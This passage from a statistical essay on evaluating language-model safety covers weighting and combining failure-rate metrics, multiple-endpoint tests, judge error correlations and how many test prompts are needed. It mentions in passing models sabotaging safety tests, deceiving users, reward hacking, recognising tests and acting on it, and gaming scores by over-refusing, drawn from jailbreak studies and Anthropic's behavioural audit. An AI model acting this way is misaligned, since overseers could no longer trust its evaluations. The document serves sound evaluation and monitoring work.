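Some developers might prefer to derive the weights from the data. One method is to use the first principal component, as Ren and colleagues did for their capability score. Its weights *w* maximise the variance of the weighted sum, wᵀVw, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here V is the covariance matrix of the metrics across models or checkpoints. The method does not account for which metrics matter.

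Suppose sycophancy varies between 15% and 25% over a training run, deception stays between 5.5% and 6.5%, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is then sycophancy alone, so deception gets a weight of zero. If deception later rose from 6% to 16%, the score would not change.

Rescaling every metric to the same variance removes this problem but introduces another, because the first principal component then follows the largest group of correlated metrics. For example, the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. If they are combined with a truthfulness test uncorrelated with both, the first component explains 63% of the total variance but gives the truthfulness test no weight. If an over-refusal benchmark is added, it will normally get the opposite sign from the refusal benchmarks, so the component becomes a measure of strictness, one of the three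 latent factors in the previous section.

A more serious problem is that past variance is a poor guide to importance. A behaviour that has not appeared at any checkpoint, such as sabotaging a safety test, has no variance and so gets no weight, even though its first appearance may be what the developer most needs to detect.

If the developer knows what kind of shift to expect, there is a formula for the weights that detect it best. Let δ be the list of expected changes in the metrics and Σ the covariance matrix of the errors in those changes. The weights

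w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

maximise the expected change in the composite relative to its noise, wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw). Statisticians know this solution as Fisher's linear discriminant. The matrix Σ has to describe the errors within a run, not the differences between finished models.

When the errors are independent, the formula weights each metric in proportion to its expected change divided by its error variance. Suppose the developer expects harmful compliance, deception, sycophancy and reward hacking to rise by the same number of points and ignores over-refusal. Using the standard errors in the table, harmful compliance gets 40% of the weight and sycophancy only 11%, because a rate near 20% fluctuates more than one near 4%. The standard error of the composite's change falls slightly, from 0.98 points with equal weights to 0.87. If the developer instead expects refusals to loosen, with harmful compliance rising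 and over-refusal falling, the formula gives over-refusal a negative weight, so a fall in over-refusal raises the composite without the developer having to reverse the metric first.

Correlated errors can even make a metric's best weight negative. Suppose two metrics have equally large errors that correlate at 0.8, and a developer expects a shift only in the first. The best weights for detecting that shift are in the proportion 1 to −0.8, because subtracting the second metric removes much of the noise that the two share. The resulting score detects that shift very well but is unsuitable as a measure of safety, because it improves when the second failure rate rises. It also stays the same if the first rate rises by four points and the second by five, because the two contributions cancel exactly.

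The optimal weights are therefore only as good as the guess about δ. Nghiem and colleagues addressed this by learning from checkpoints already labelled dangerous or safe. A developer who lacks such labels, or is worried about failures that have not appeared in earlier runs, loses little by keeping the weights equal. Weights chosen for detection may also stop working once the score influences training, as discussed in a later section.

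### Mean, geometric mean or worst component

An arithmetic mean lets any improvement compensate for any decline of the same size. Two common alternatives restrict this.

| Method | Baseline checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| Geometric mean | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Worst component | 20% | 23% |

The geometric mean of five rates is the fifth root of their product. It depends on proportional changes, so doubling any one rate raises the score by 15%, whether the rate went from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. The rise in harmful compliance from 4% to 6% therefore raises the score more than the rise in sycophancy does. But over-refusal fell from 8% to 5%, a larger proportional change, which more than cancels the effect of the rise in harmful compliance.

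When higher values are better, the geometric mean penalizes a model that does badly on any one component, which is why people often choose it. With failure rates the effect is reversed, because a single rate of 0% makes the whole product zero. A model that never refused a harmless request would then get a perfect score however much it deceived its users. Converting the failure rates to success rates (96%, 94%, 80%, 90% and 92% at the baseline) fixes this. The geometric mean then falls from 90.2% to 88.7%. The arithmetic mean falls by almost the same amount, from 90.4% to 89.0%, because the two means differ much only when some component is far below the rest.

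When the score is the worst component's failure rate, low rates on other components can't offset a high one. In the example, the score equals the sycophancy rate, so harmful compliance could rise from 4% to 19% without changing the score, as long as sycophancy stayed at 20%. The highest failure rate isn't necessarily the most harmful one, since a flattering answer about a poem does less damage than working instructions for a weapon. The method therefore makes sense only if every component is on a common scale of harm.

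*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each. Two judges rated the models' written reasoning and final answers against 20 safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. The paper reports both the mean and the maximum of these ratings, and counts a text as unsafe when the maximum is at least 4. An answer that gets a 5 on one principle and a 1 on the other 19 has a mean of only 1.2 but a maximum of 5. Mean severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answers for every model, but the largest gap was just 0.028 points. Severe cases, including dangerous reasoning followed by a harmless-looking refusal, were too rare to change the mean much, but they could be identified from the maximum.

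### A geometric mean over twelve models

The composite in Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, shows several of these choices at work. Pal gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly worded and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts, and combined four measurements:

- the share of wrapped requests that the model carried out
- the share of replies to wrapped requests that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
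- the uplift, meaning how many points higher the success rate was with wrapping than without
- the gap between success rates for cybercrime requests and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Min-max scaling across the twelve models converts each measurement to a sub-score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest, and the composite is the geometric mean of the four sub-scores. For example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, carried out 25.4% of wrapped requests. Rates across the twelve models ranged from 9.4% to 70.8%, so its first sub-score is (70.8 − 25.4) / (70.8 − 9.4), or 74 out of 100. Its other three sub-scores are about 72, 75 and 94, which gives a composite score of 78.

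Gemini-2.5-Pro gets 100 because it was the best of the twelve models on every measurement, even though it carried out nearly one in ten wrapped requests. The smallest Qwen model gets 0. If Pal had left out that Qwen model, the one-billion-parameter Llama would have had the highest jailbreak success rate in the pool, and the Llama's composite score would have dropped from about 20 to 0 with no change in its behaviour.

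Pal notes that the uplift and the success rate on wrapped requests correlate at 0.996, so the composite counts jailbreak success twice. They correlate so closely because the uplift is the wrapped rate minus the plain rate, and most models carried out few of the plain requests. Removing the uplift from the composite would raise the score of Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model that resisted jailbreaks poorly, from about 58 to about 62.

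A model can also get a better safety score by obeying harmful requests more often, because the success rate on plain requests enters the composite only through the uplift, where it is subtracted. If Phi-3.5-mini had carried out 14.8% of the plain requests instead of 4.8%, with everything else unchanged, its uplift would have been ten points lower and its composite would have risen from 78 to about 83. Pal presents the composite as a description of the models' profiles, not as a calibrated metric. These calculations support that caution, and the composite would be unsuitable for tracking checkpoints.

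### Anthropic's score for misaligned behaviour

Anthropic publishes a different kind of overall score, drawn from its automated behavioural audit. In the audit, an investigator model puts the model under study into simulated situations, such as a request for help with fraud or a chance to tamper with a safety measure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) describes about 1,300 scenarios, each run by two different investigators, for a total of about 2,600 sessions for each model studied. A judge model reads each session and scores it out of 10 on several dozen dimensions.

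The card defines one of these dimensions, "misaligned behavior", as a catch-all for concerning behaviour, covering both cooperation with human misuse and harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. User deception, sycophancy and over-refusal are dimensions with their own scores, and the card gives no formula for combining those scores into the catch-all. The published figure is therefore an average of single overall judgements, one for each session. Petri, a public version of the audit, works similarly with 346 scenarios, but three judge models from different companies score each session and Petri averages their scores.

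Unlike a weighted average, an overall judgement can penalise behaviour that nobody thought to list. It also avoids adding up overlapping dimensions such as fraud and cooperation with misuse. However, the weights are not explicit, so nobody can look up how many points the judge deducts for a lie compared with a deleted file. The score could also change with the judge or its instructions, so a developer comparing checkpoints would need to keep both fixed.

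The definition mentions misuse and harmful actions but not excessive caution, so a model could probably improve its score by refusing more. Scoring over-refusal separately makes this visible. It also keeps a fall in over-refusal from directly offsetting a rise in misaligned behaviour, which can happen in the plain average of the five rates.

Averaging over sessions still dilutes rare failures. If the judge's score rose by eight points in 26 of the 2,600 sessions, the average would rise by only 0.08. An alternative is to report the share of sessions that reach a threshold. Anthropic does this in a different measurement, its audit of internal signs that a model recognises a test and acts on it. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company grades those transcripts from 1 to 10 and reports the share that score 6 or higher, which was 43%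 for Claude Mythos 5.2. If the 26 sessions rose from below 6 to above it, the share would rise by one percentage point, and the developer would know there were 26 sessions to read.

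## When does a composite detect a shift that single metrics miss?

A composite can detect a shift that single metrics miss when several behaviours get worse together, each by too little to distinguish from chance. In the running example, four of the five failure rates rose by two or three points. Whether a test detects these increases depends on how the developer combines the results.

### Testing the metrics one at a time

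In the previous section, we divided each change by its standard error to get a z-value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to language model testing, uses z-values to test whether two scores really differ.

To two decimal places, the z-values are 1.45 for harmful compliance, 1.24 for deception, 1.16 for sycophancy, 1.49 for reward hacking and −1.93 for over-refusal. (If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt usually gives a smaller standard error, as the next section explains.)

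If the model has not changed, z-values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of them fall beyond 1.96 in either direction. None of the five is that far from zero, so none is significant at the 5% level. A test only for increases has a lower threshold of 1.645, but the largest increase is 1.49. The fall in over-refusal would be significant only if the developer had decided beforehand to test for a fall.

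These thresholds also don't account for running five tests. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each metric is then allowed a 1% false alarm rate instead of 5%, which raises the threshold for an increase to 2.33, and nothing in the example comes close to that. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% whether or not the errors are correlated.

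### Adding the z-values

Medical statisticians have had this problem for decades. A drug may slightly improve pain, sleep and mobility without a convincing effect on any one of them. O'Brien (1984), in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints*, compared several tests for such cases, including one that simply adds up the standardised effects. If the errors are independent, the test statistic is

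Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

The sum of *k* independent errors has a standard deviation of √k, so dividing the sum by √k brings the standard deviation back to 1, and the ordinary thresholds apply. For the four metrics that rose, the sum is 5.34 and Z is 5.34/2, or 2.67. If the model had not changed, a value this high would occur about 0.4% of the time.

| Test | Result | 5% threshold | Shift detected? |
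|---|---|---|---|
| Each metric alone, increases only | 1.49 at most | 1.645 (2.33 corrected) | no |
| Sum of four, without over-refusal | 2.67 | 1.645 | yes |
| Sum of five, fall in over-refusal counted as improvement | 1.52 | 1.645 | no |
| Sum of five, fall in over-refusal counted as loosening | 3.25 | 1.645 | yes |
| Sum of squares of all five | 10.9 | 11.07 | no |

Counting the fall in over-refusal as an improvement takes 1.93 off the sum, and including this fifth metric raises the divisor from 2 to 2.24. Most of the drop in Z comes from the subtraction, because Z would still have been 2.39 if over-refusal had stayed the same.

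The three sums measure different things. The 1.52 tests whether the model fails more often overall, with each failure rate measured in standard errors. The 3.25 tests whether it has become worse in four ways and also less inclined to refuse. The 2.67 excludes over-refusal, which is reported separately, as the previous section recommended by default for monitoring. If the developer chose that default before the run, they can conclude that the model has probably changed.

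The sum of squares is a version of Hotelling's T-squared, a test for a change in any direction. Squaring removes the signs, so a fall counts as much as a rise:

1.45² + 1.24² + 1.16² + 1.49² + 1.93² = 10.9

With five independent metrics and no change, the sum of squared z-values exceeds 11.07 only 5% of the time, and the example falls just below that threshold. The general form of the sum is T-squared = zᵀR⁻¹z, where R is the matrix of correlations between the errors. The 11.07 threshold assumes that R is known or comes from a large sample. When errors are correlated, the test gives extra weight to changes that go against the correlation. For example, if two errors correlate at 0.5 and both z-values are 2, T-squared is 5.3, which is below the two-metric threshold of 5.99. If one z-value is 2 and the other is −2, T-squared is 16, which is above it.

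A test that covers every direction has less power in the direction the developer cares about most. If all five metrics rose by the same number of standard errors, the sum of squares would exceed its threshold once each had risen by 1.49, whereas O'Brien's sum would exceed its threshold at 0.74. *Multiple Endpoints* (Tamhane and Logan, 2003), a review of such tests, makes the same criticism of T-squared for treatments expected to help on every measure.

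### How correlated errors reduce the gain

Both thresholds assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that each of *k* metrics truly shifts by *d* standard errors and that the errors of every pair correlate at *r*. The expected sum of the z-values is kd. Its variance has a contribution of 1 from each metric and 2r from each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs, a total of k + k(k − 1)r. Dividing the expected sum by its standard deviation gives the signal of the composite:

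kd / √(k + k(k − 1)r) = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

So combining the metrics multiplies the signal of one metric by the square root on the right. For five metrics, the multiplier is 2.24 if their errors are independent, 1.29 if the errors correlate at 0.5, and 1.04 if they correlate at 0.9. The multiplier can never exceed 1/√r, however many metrics we combine, so with a correlation of 0.5 it stays below 1.42.

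Ignoring the correlation between metrics also changes the false alarm rate. With four metrics and a correlation of 0.5, the sum divided by 2 has a standard deviation of 1.58 instead of 1, so a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 15%. O'Brien's test corrects for this by dividing the sum of the metrics by the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix. This reduces the result of 2.67 to 1.69, which barely passes and would fail if the correlation were above about 0.54.

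O'Brien also proposed a version that gives less weight to metrics with overlapping errors. If two of three metrics have errors that correlate at 0.8 and the third is independent, their weights are 0.56, 0.56 and 1. This is the previous section's optimal weighting for when every metric is expected to shift by the same number of standard errors. Tamhane and Logan still recommend the unweighted sum, partly because estimated weights can be negative. *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy* adds that the weighted test can raise far too many false alarms in small samples.

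### When only one behaviour changes

If only one of five independent metrics moves, averaging weakens the signal because the other four add only noise. The composite's signal is d/√5, or 45% of the signal in the affected metric alone. At least three of the five must move equally before the composite has a larger signal than any one of them.

This table gives the probability that each test detects a shift under three patterns of true change, assuming five independent metrics and a false alarm rate of about 5%. The Bonferroni test checks only for increases.

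| True change, in standard errors | O'Brien's sum | Hotelling's T-squared | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five rise by 1.5 | 96% | 74% | 68% |
| One rises by 3, four stay the same | 38% | 62% | 76% |
| Three rise by 1.5, two fall by 1.5 | 17% | 74% | 50% |

O'Brien's sum is best for a general decline, Bonferroni for a decline in one behaviour, and T-squared for an unpredicted mixture of rises and falls. If evaluators predicted the mixture and reversed the signs of the two falling metrics beforehand, the sum would again detect it 96% of the time. The US drug regulator, the FDA, gives similar advice about trials that combine several measurements into one rating per patient. It says the method may be efficient if the components generally move in the same direction, but may be less able to detect an effect if they don't.

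There is direct evidence of this trade-off in language models, although it comes from capability tests. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had made it less accurate. They ran each compressed model and its original on up to six benchmarks, with about 25,000 questions in total. For each benchmark, they counted the questions that only the original got right and those that only the compressed model did. If compression had done no harm, the two counts should be about equal.

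They combined the benchmarks in three ways. One test pooled the counts. A second took the benchmark with the largest standardised drop and used simulation to find how often chance alone would produce a largest drop of that size. The third was Fisher's method, which combines the benchmarks' p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.)

After the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model were rounded to eight bits, 577 answers went from right to wrong and 549 went from wrong to right. The pooled test found no evidence of a decline (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, 17 answers got worse and only 4 improved, and the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. The largest benchmark in the pool had a net gain of 25 answers, which offset nearly half of the net loss of 53 on the other five. The GPQA result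 may still be due to chance, since the main results include 17 such comparisons.

When Kübler and colleagues instead compressed the memory that the same model uses while generating text, accuracy fell by only 0.79 points overall. The losses were spread over the three largest benchmarks, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.00002, against 0.0009 for the largest-drop test. In simulations with up to 20 tasks, pooling likewise had the most power when every task got worse, the largest-drop test had the most when only one did, and Fisher's method came in between.

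Fisher's method treats improvements differently from a sum of the metrics. It adds up −2 ln(p) over the metrics, using each metric's p-value for an increase. A metric that improved has a p-value near 1, so it barely changes the total. For the four rising metrics in the running example, the combined p-value is 0.014. Including over-refusal, which improved, raises it only to 0.037, so the result is still significant, whereas the five-metric sum of 1.52 was not. A developer worried that improvements might hide deterioration could reasonably prefer Fisher's method, as long as the metrics' errors are independent.

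Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests detects a decline. This covers more patterns of decline, but the overall false alarm rate could reach 15% if each test has a 5% false alarm rate. In their simulations it was usually lower, because the tests tend to raise false alarms on the same data.

### Which correlation belongs in the formula

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between two metrics' errors, not between their scores across models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, for instance, correlate at 0.89 across models, but their sampling errors are independent. If both metrics shift equally, adding the second benchmark improves the signal by 41%, but using 0.89 as *r* would put the improvement at only 3%.

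Companies that run online experiments face the same problem when they look for quick measurements, such as clicks, that predict slower ones, such as customer retention. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) separates the covariance of true effects across experiments from the covariance of sampling errors within an experiment, much as an earlier section did with real changes and errors within a training run.

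The error correlation can be strong enough to look like a real relationship. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes placebo experiments made by randomly reshuffling which customers count as treated. The treatment has no effect in these experiments, but metrics still appear closely related across them because they were all measured on the same customers. The error correlation can also have the opposite sign from the true correlation. In simulations in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), the true effects on two metrics were negatively correlated and the noise was positively correlated. When the true effects varied little or the samples were small, the noise outweighed the true effects.

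A developer can run a similar placebo test on two checkpoints. A program randomly decides for each prompt whether to swap the two checkpoints' answers, keeping each answer's grades together, and then recalculates the z-values. The correlations between these z-values over a few thousand repetitions estimate *r*. They reflect shared prompts but miss some other causes of correlated errors.

### Where correlated errors come from

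**Shared prompts.** The five metrics in the example each have their own 500 prompts. Grading one set of conversations for several behaviours would require fewer conversations, but it would correlate the metrics' sampling errors. Suppose a developer grades the same 500 conversations for deception and sycophancy, with failure rates of 6% and 20%. If half of the deceptive answers are also sycophantic, the two metrics' sampling errors have a correlation of about 0.19. If all of them are, the correlation is about 0.51. Using different wordings of the same scenario for different metrics can also correlate their errors.

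A shared judge with constant error rates makes real shifts look smaller but does not create false ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the judge's errors with two rates, sensitivity and specificity. For a safety metric, sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The measured change is the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, a true rise of 2.5 points would appear as 1.5 points.

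A composite can show a false shift if the judge's error rates change between checkpoints, for instance because the model starts to write longer answers that the judge misreads. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of acceptable answers at the baseline and 4% at the later checkpoint. The four failure rates in the example would then rise by between 1.6 and 1.9 points with no change in the model's real behaviour, almost the pattern in the table. No single metric's expected z-value would be above 1.4, but the four-metric composite's would be about 1.8, enough to pass the test. The composite detects the change in the judge's errors because it is good at detecting small changes common to all its components. Using more prompts would make this false result look more convincing.

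A judge's errors may change as the model it scores improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to judge other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and it underrated more accurate models. If a model overtakes its judge in accuracy during training, the judge could therefore overrate early checkpoints and underrate later ones.

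The usual remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of answers graded by people, then correct for them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for both models can give the wrong direction for the difference between them, with high apparent confidence. The human-graded sample should therefore include answers from both checkpoints.

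Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)r), whose square root is the signal multiplier above, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

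Giving each metric its own judge should reduce the problem, but probably won't remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that choosing judges from different families or prompting them differently did not eliminate their shared errors. The judges in both studies graded the same items, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of different judges grading different safety metrics.

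**Checkpoint noise.** A training step can temporarily make a model more talkative or more compliant, which could affect several metrics at once even if they use different prompts and judges. Direct measurements of this effect on safety metrics are lacking. In a related case, *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that the errors in two scores assigned to individual training examples correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. If the errors of five safety metrics correlated that strongly, the signal multiplier would be 1.54 instead of 2.24. A later section covers the size of checkpoint noise and how to allow for it.

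Correlated errors can have opposite signs. If a judge starts counting half-answers as refusals, measured harmful compliance falls and measured over-refusal rises. These errors partly cancel in a plain sum, but they add up if the developer reverses the sign of over-refusal to measure loosening. The composite with the largest result in the example, 3.25, is therefore also the most exposed to this mistake.

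### Finding out which metrics changed

A significant composite shows that something got worse but doesn't show which metrics did. *Procedures for Two-Sample Comparisons with Multiple Endpoints Controlling the Experimentwise Error Rate* calls this the main disadvantage of O'Brien's approach for doctors, who want to know which symptoms a drug affected. As a remedy, it describes a closed test, in which the developer also tests smaller groups of metrics. A group counts as having changed only if its own test and the tests of all larger groups containing it are significant. This keeps the chance of any false claim at 5% without further correction.

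None of the four rising metrics passes alone, but every combination of them does. All four together give 2.67, and groups of three give between 2.22 and 2.41. The weakest pair, deception and sycophancy, gives (1.24 + 1.16)/√2, or 1.69.

Since every pair passed, the developer can conclude, at the 5% level, that at least three of the four behaviours got worse. If two of them had not got worse, that pair would have passed only by a false alarm. The data don't show which three got worse. To find out, the developer could run more prompts on each metric or read the failed answers.

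### Choosing directions and weights before seeing the results

The 5% false alarm rate holds only if the developer specifies the test before looking at the data. If the developer sees the results first and then adds over-refusal, subtracts it or leaves it out, depending on which gives the highest value, the false alarm rate rises to almost 9%. If the developer chooses the direction of all five metrics this way, so that every change counts as a deterioration, the test raises a false alarm more than half the time.

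Choosing the weights after seeing the results is even worse. If the errors are independent, the composite looks most significant when the weights are proportional to the z-values, and it then equals the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example that is 3.30, which is well above the threshold of 1.645 but just below √11.07, or 3.33, the correct threshold for weights chosen this way. This is the same as the T-squared test, which in effect uses the data to choose the direction and weights, and has a higher threshold to account for that.

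In a close case, the result can depend on the units used to combine the metrics. The five-metric sum of z-values gives 1.52, which falls below the detection threshold. The average of the five failure rates rose by 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.84, which gives 1.66 and exceeds the threshold. Both composites are reasonable, and both count the change in over-refusal as an improvement. After seeing the numbers, a developer under pressure to finish a training run could choose the first, and a worried safety team could choose the second.

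Drug companies have a similar incentive after a failed trial to search the data for an analysis that succeeds. In draft guidance quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the FDA warns that a company's wish for a positive outcome can affect which analyses it picks and so distort its findings. Under the guidance, companies can use such analyses to form hypotheses for later trials, but not as definitive results.

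A developer who notices an unexpected pattern can test it on new prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. One language model compares answers from before and after an intervention and proposes a difference. Another model then scores how well answers to new prompts fit that description, without labels showing which version wrote them. The method accepts the difference only if the scores separate the two versions after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In a comparison between a Llama model and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed this test on one set of prompts, and about 25 of 50 passed on another.

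In the running example, the developer could use half of the prompts to choose the orientation and weights and the other half for the test. The standard errors in the test would be about 41% larger, so a four-metric composite with the same average changes would give 1.89 instead of 2.67. It would still pass, but by a much smaller margin. Choosing the orientation and weights before the run would leave all 500 prompts per metric for the test.

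## How many test prompts are needed?

With 500 prompts per metric, no single test in the running example detected a rise. Miller gives a formula for choosing the number of prompts in advance:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here A is the baseline checkpoint, B is the later one, and both answer the same *n* prompts. The other terms are:

- δ, the smallest shift that the developer wants to detect, such as 0.02 for two percentage points
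- z_{α/2}, which depends on the false alarm rate α and equals 1.96 for a 5% rate in a test for changes in either direction
- z_β, which depends on β, the chance of missing a shift of size δ, and equals 0.84 for 80% power (β = 20%)
- ω², the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt, where the true change is the difference between the two checkpoints' long-run failure rates on that prompt
- σ_A² and σ_B², the average variance in a checkpoint's grades when it answers the same prompt again and again
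- K_A and K_B, the number of answers per prompt that the developer collects from each checkpoint

With one answer per prompt, the middle bracket is the variance of the difference between the two grades, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. If the checkpoints answer separate sets of prompts, this variance is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B). If harmful compliance rises from 4% to 6%, the variance is 0.0384 + 0.0564 = 0.0948, and the formula gives 2.80² × 0.0948 / 0.02², or about 1,860 prompts per checkpoint.

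With 500 prompts, the test would detect this rise only 31% of the time. It would reach 80% power only if harmful compliance rose from 4% to about 8.2%. Because δ is squared, halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Stricter thresholds also require more prompts. For example, the Bonferroni correction for five metrics raises the number from 1,860 to about 2,770. None of these figures accounts for checkpoint noise, which more prompts cannot remove.

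A test with low power also exaggerates the shifts it detects, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. With 500 prompts, a measured rise in harmful compliance is significant only if it is at least about 2.7 points. If the true rise is two points, every significant result overstates it, and the average significant result is about 3.6 points.

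### Giving both checkpoints the same prompts

The developer can almost halve the number of prompts by using the same ones at both checkpoints. If the test happens to contain too many prompts that are likely to make either checkpoint fail, both failure rates go up, but much of the excess cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. When the two checkpoints' grades correlate at 0.5, the variance falls from 0.0948 to 0.0483, and the number of prompts needed falls from 1,860 to about 950.

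Suppose the baseline checkpoint fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts and the later one fails on 60. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail on about 26 of the same prompts, leaving 14 on which only the baseline fails and 34 on which only the later checkpoint fails. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for such data, uses only the prompts on which the checkpoints differ. Its statistic is (34 − 14)² / (34 + 14), or 8.3, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. With 1,000 separate prompts for each checkpoint, the same failure rates would give a comparable statistic of only 4.2.

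A correlation of 0.5 between two checkpoints' scores is a reasonable first guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. If both models have the same variance, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and safety metrics could behave differently.

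A developer can better estimate the correlation by running the baseline checkpoint twice. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their tests, the typical model got a different grade on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25% of TruthfulQA prompts. Disagreement of 2.8% would correspond to a correlation of 0.64 between the two runs on a metric with a 4% failure rate, while 25% would correspond to only 0.22 on a metric with a 20% failure rate. Pairing would save far fewer prompts in the second case.

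### Where repeated answers stop helping

Asking each question several times and averaging the grades reduces σ_A² and σ_B² but leaves ω² unchanged. In Miller's example for a single model, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

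The limit is higher when two similar models answer the same questions, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. On the mathematics test MATH500, Wang found that the questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of the difference as the randomness of the answers did, and therefore less than a quarter as much to the variance. The next table assumes a variance ratio of exactly one quarter for harmful compliance, with the same rise from 4% to 6%.

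| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Total answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 |
| 2 | 570 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 380 | 1,520 |
| 10 | 270 | 2,700 |
| unlimited | 190 | unlimited |

Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but increases the total number of answers. Writing more prompts is therefore better when it is easy to do. Repetition makes sense when good prompts are scarce, as with realistic agent tasks that take days to build. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 programming problems. Wang estimates that the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison, by 8 points in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 points in a paired one that averages over many answers to each problem.

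Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, as a shortcut for removing the noise. The model may behave differently at the new temperature, and the variance can grow. In his true-or-false example, a model that gave mixed answers to many questions becomes either always right or always wrong on each of them, which triples the variance between questions.

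### Ten versions of the same request

The formula assumes independent prompts. A test set that wraps each harmful request in ten jailbreaks violates this assumption, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse several others. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding the covariances between prompts from the same group. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages and 1.10 for another reading test. A ratio of 3.05 means the test needs more than nine times as many prompts as the naive calculation gives.

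For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between grades within a group. If 500 prompts are 50 requests in ten versions each and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the test is as precise as one with 91 independent prompts. When both checkpoints answer the same prompts, ρ should be the correlation between the changes in grades. This correlation may be lower, since pairing removes whatever stayed the same between checkpoints.

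Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when school mathematics problems are generated from the same templates. A small Qwen model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Grouping mattered less for programming tasks from the same software project, where the standard deviation rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points when 40 tasks came from two projects instead of a random selection.

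Qiu also found that results from earlier evaluations can predict the loss of precision fairly well, so a developer who tests many checkpoints can use past results to plan the next test.

### Failures that almost never happen

Suppose a developer asks a model for help with a biological weapon 300 times and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still refuse all 300 independent prompts about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). The 300 refusals therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

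Detecting a rise is even harder. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per checkpoint, or about 1,200 if the developer uses the same prompts at both checkpoints and the grades correlate at 0.5. Without this pairing, detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts per checkpoint.

The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading when a test finds no failures, because it equals zero, which would mean the failure rate is known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually far too narrow for small tests, and recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred prompts.

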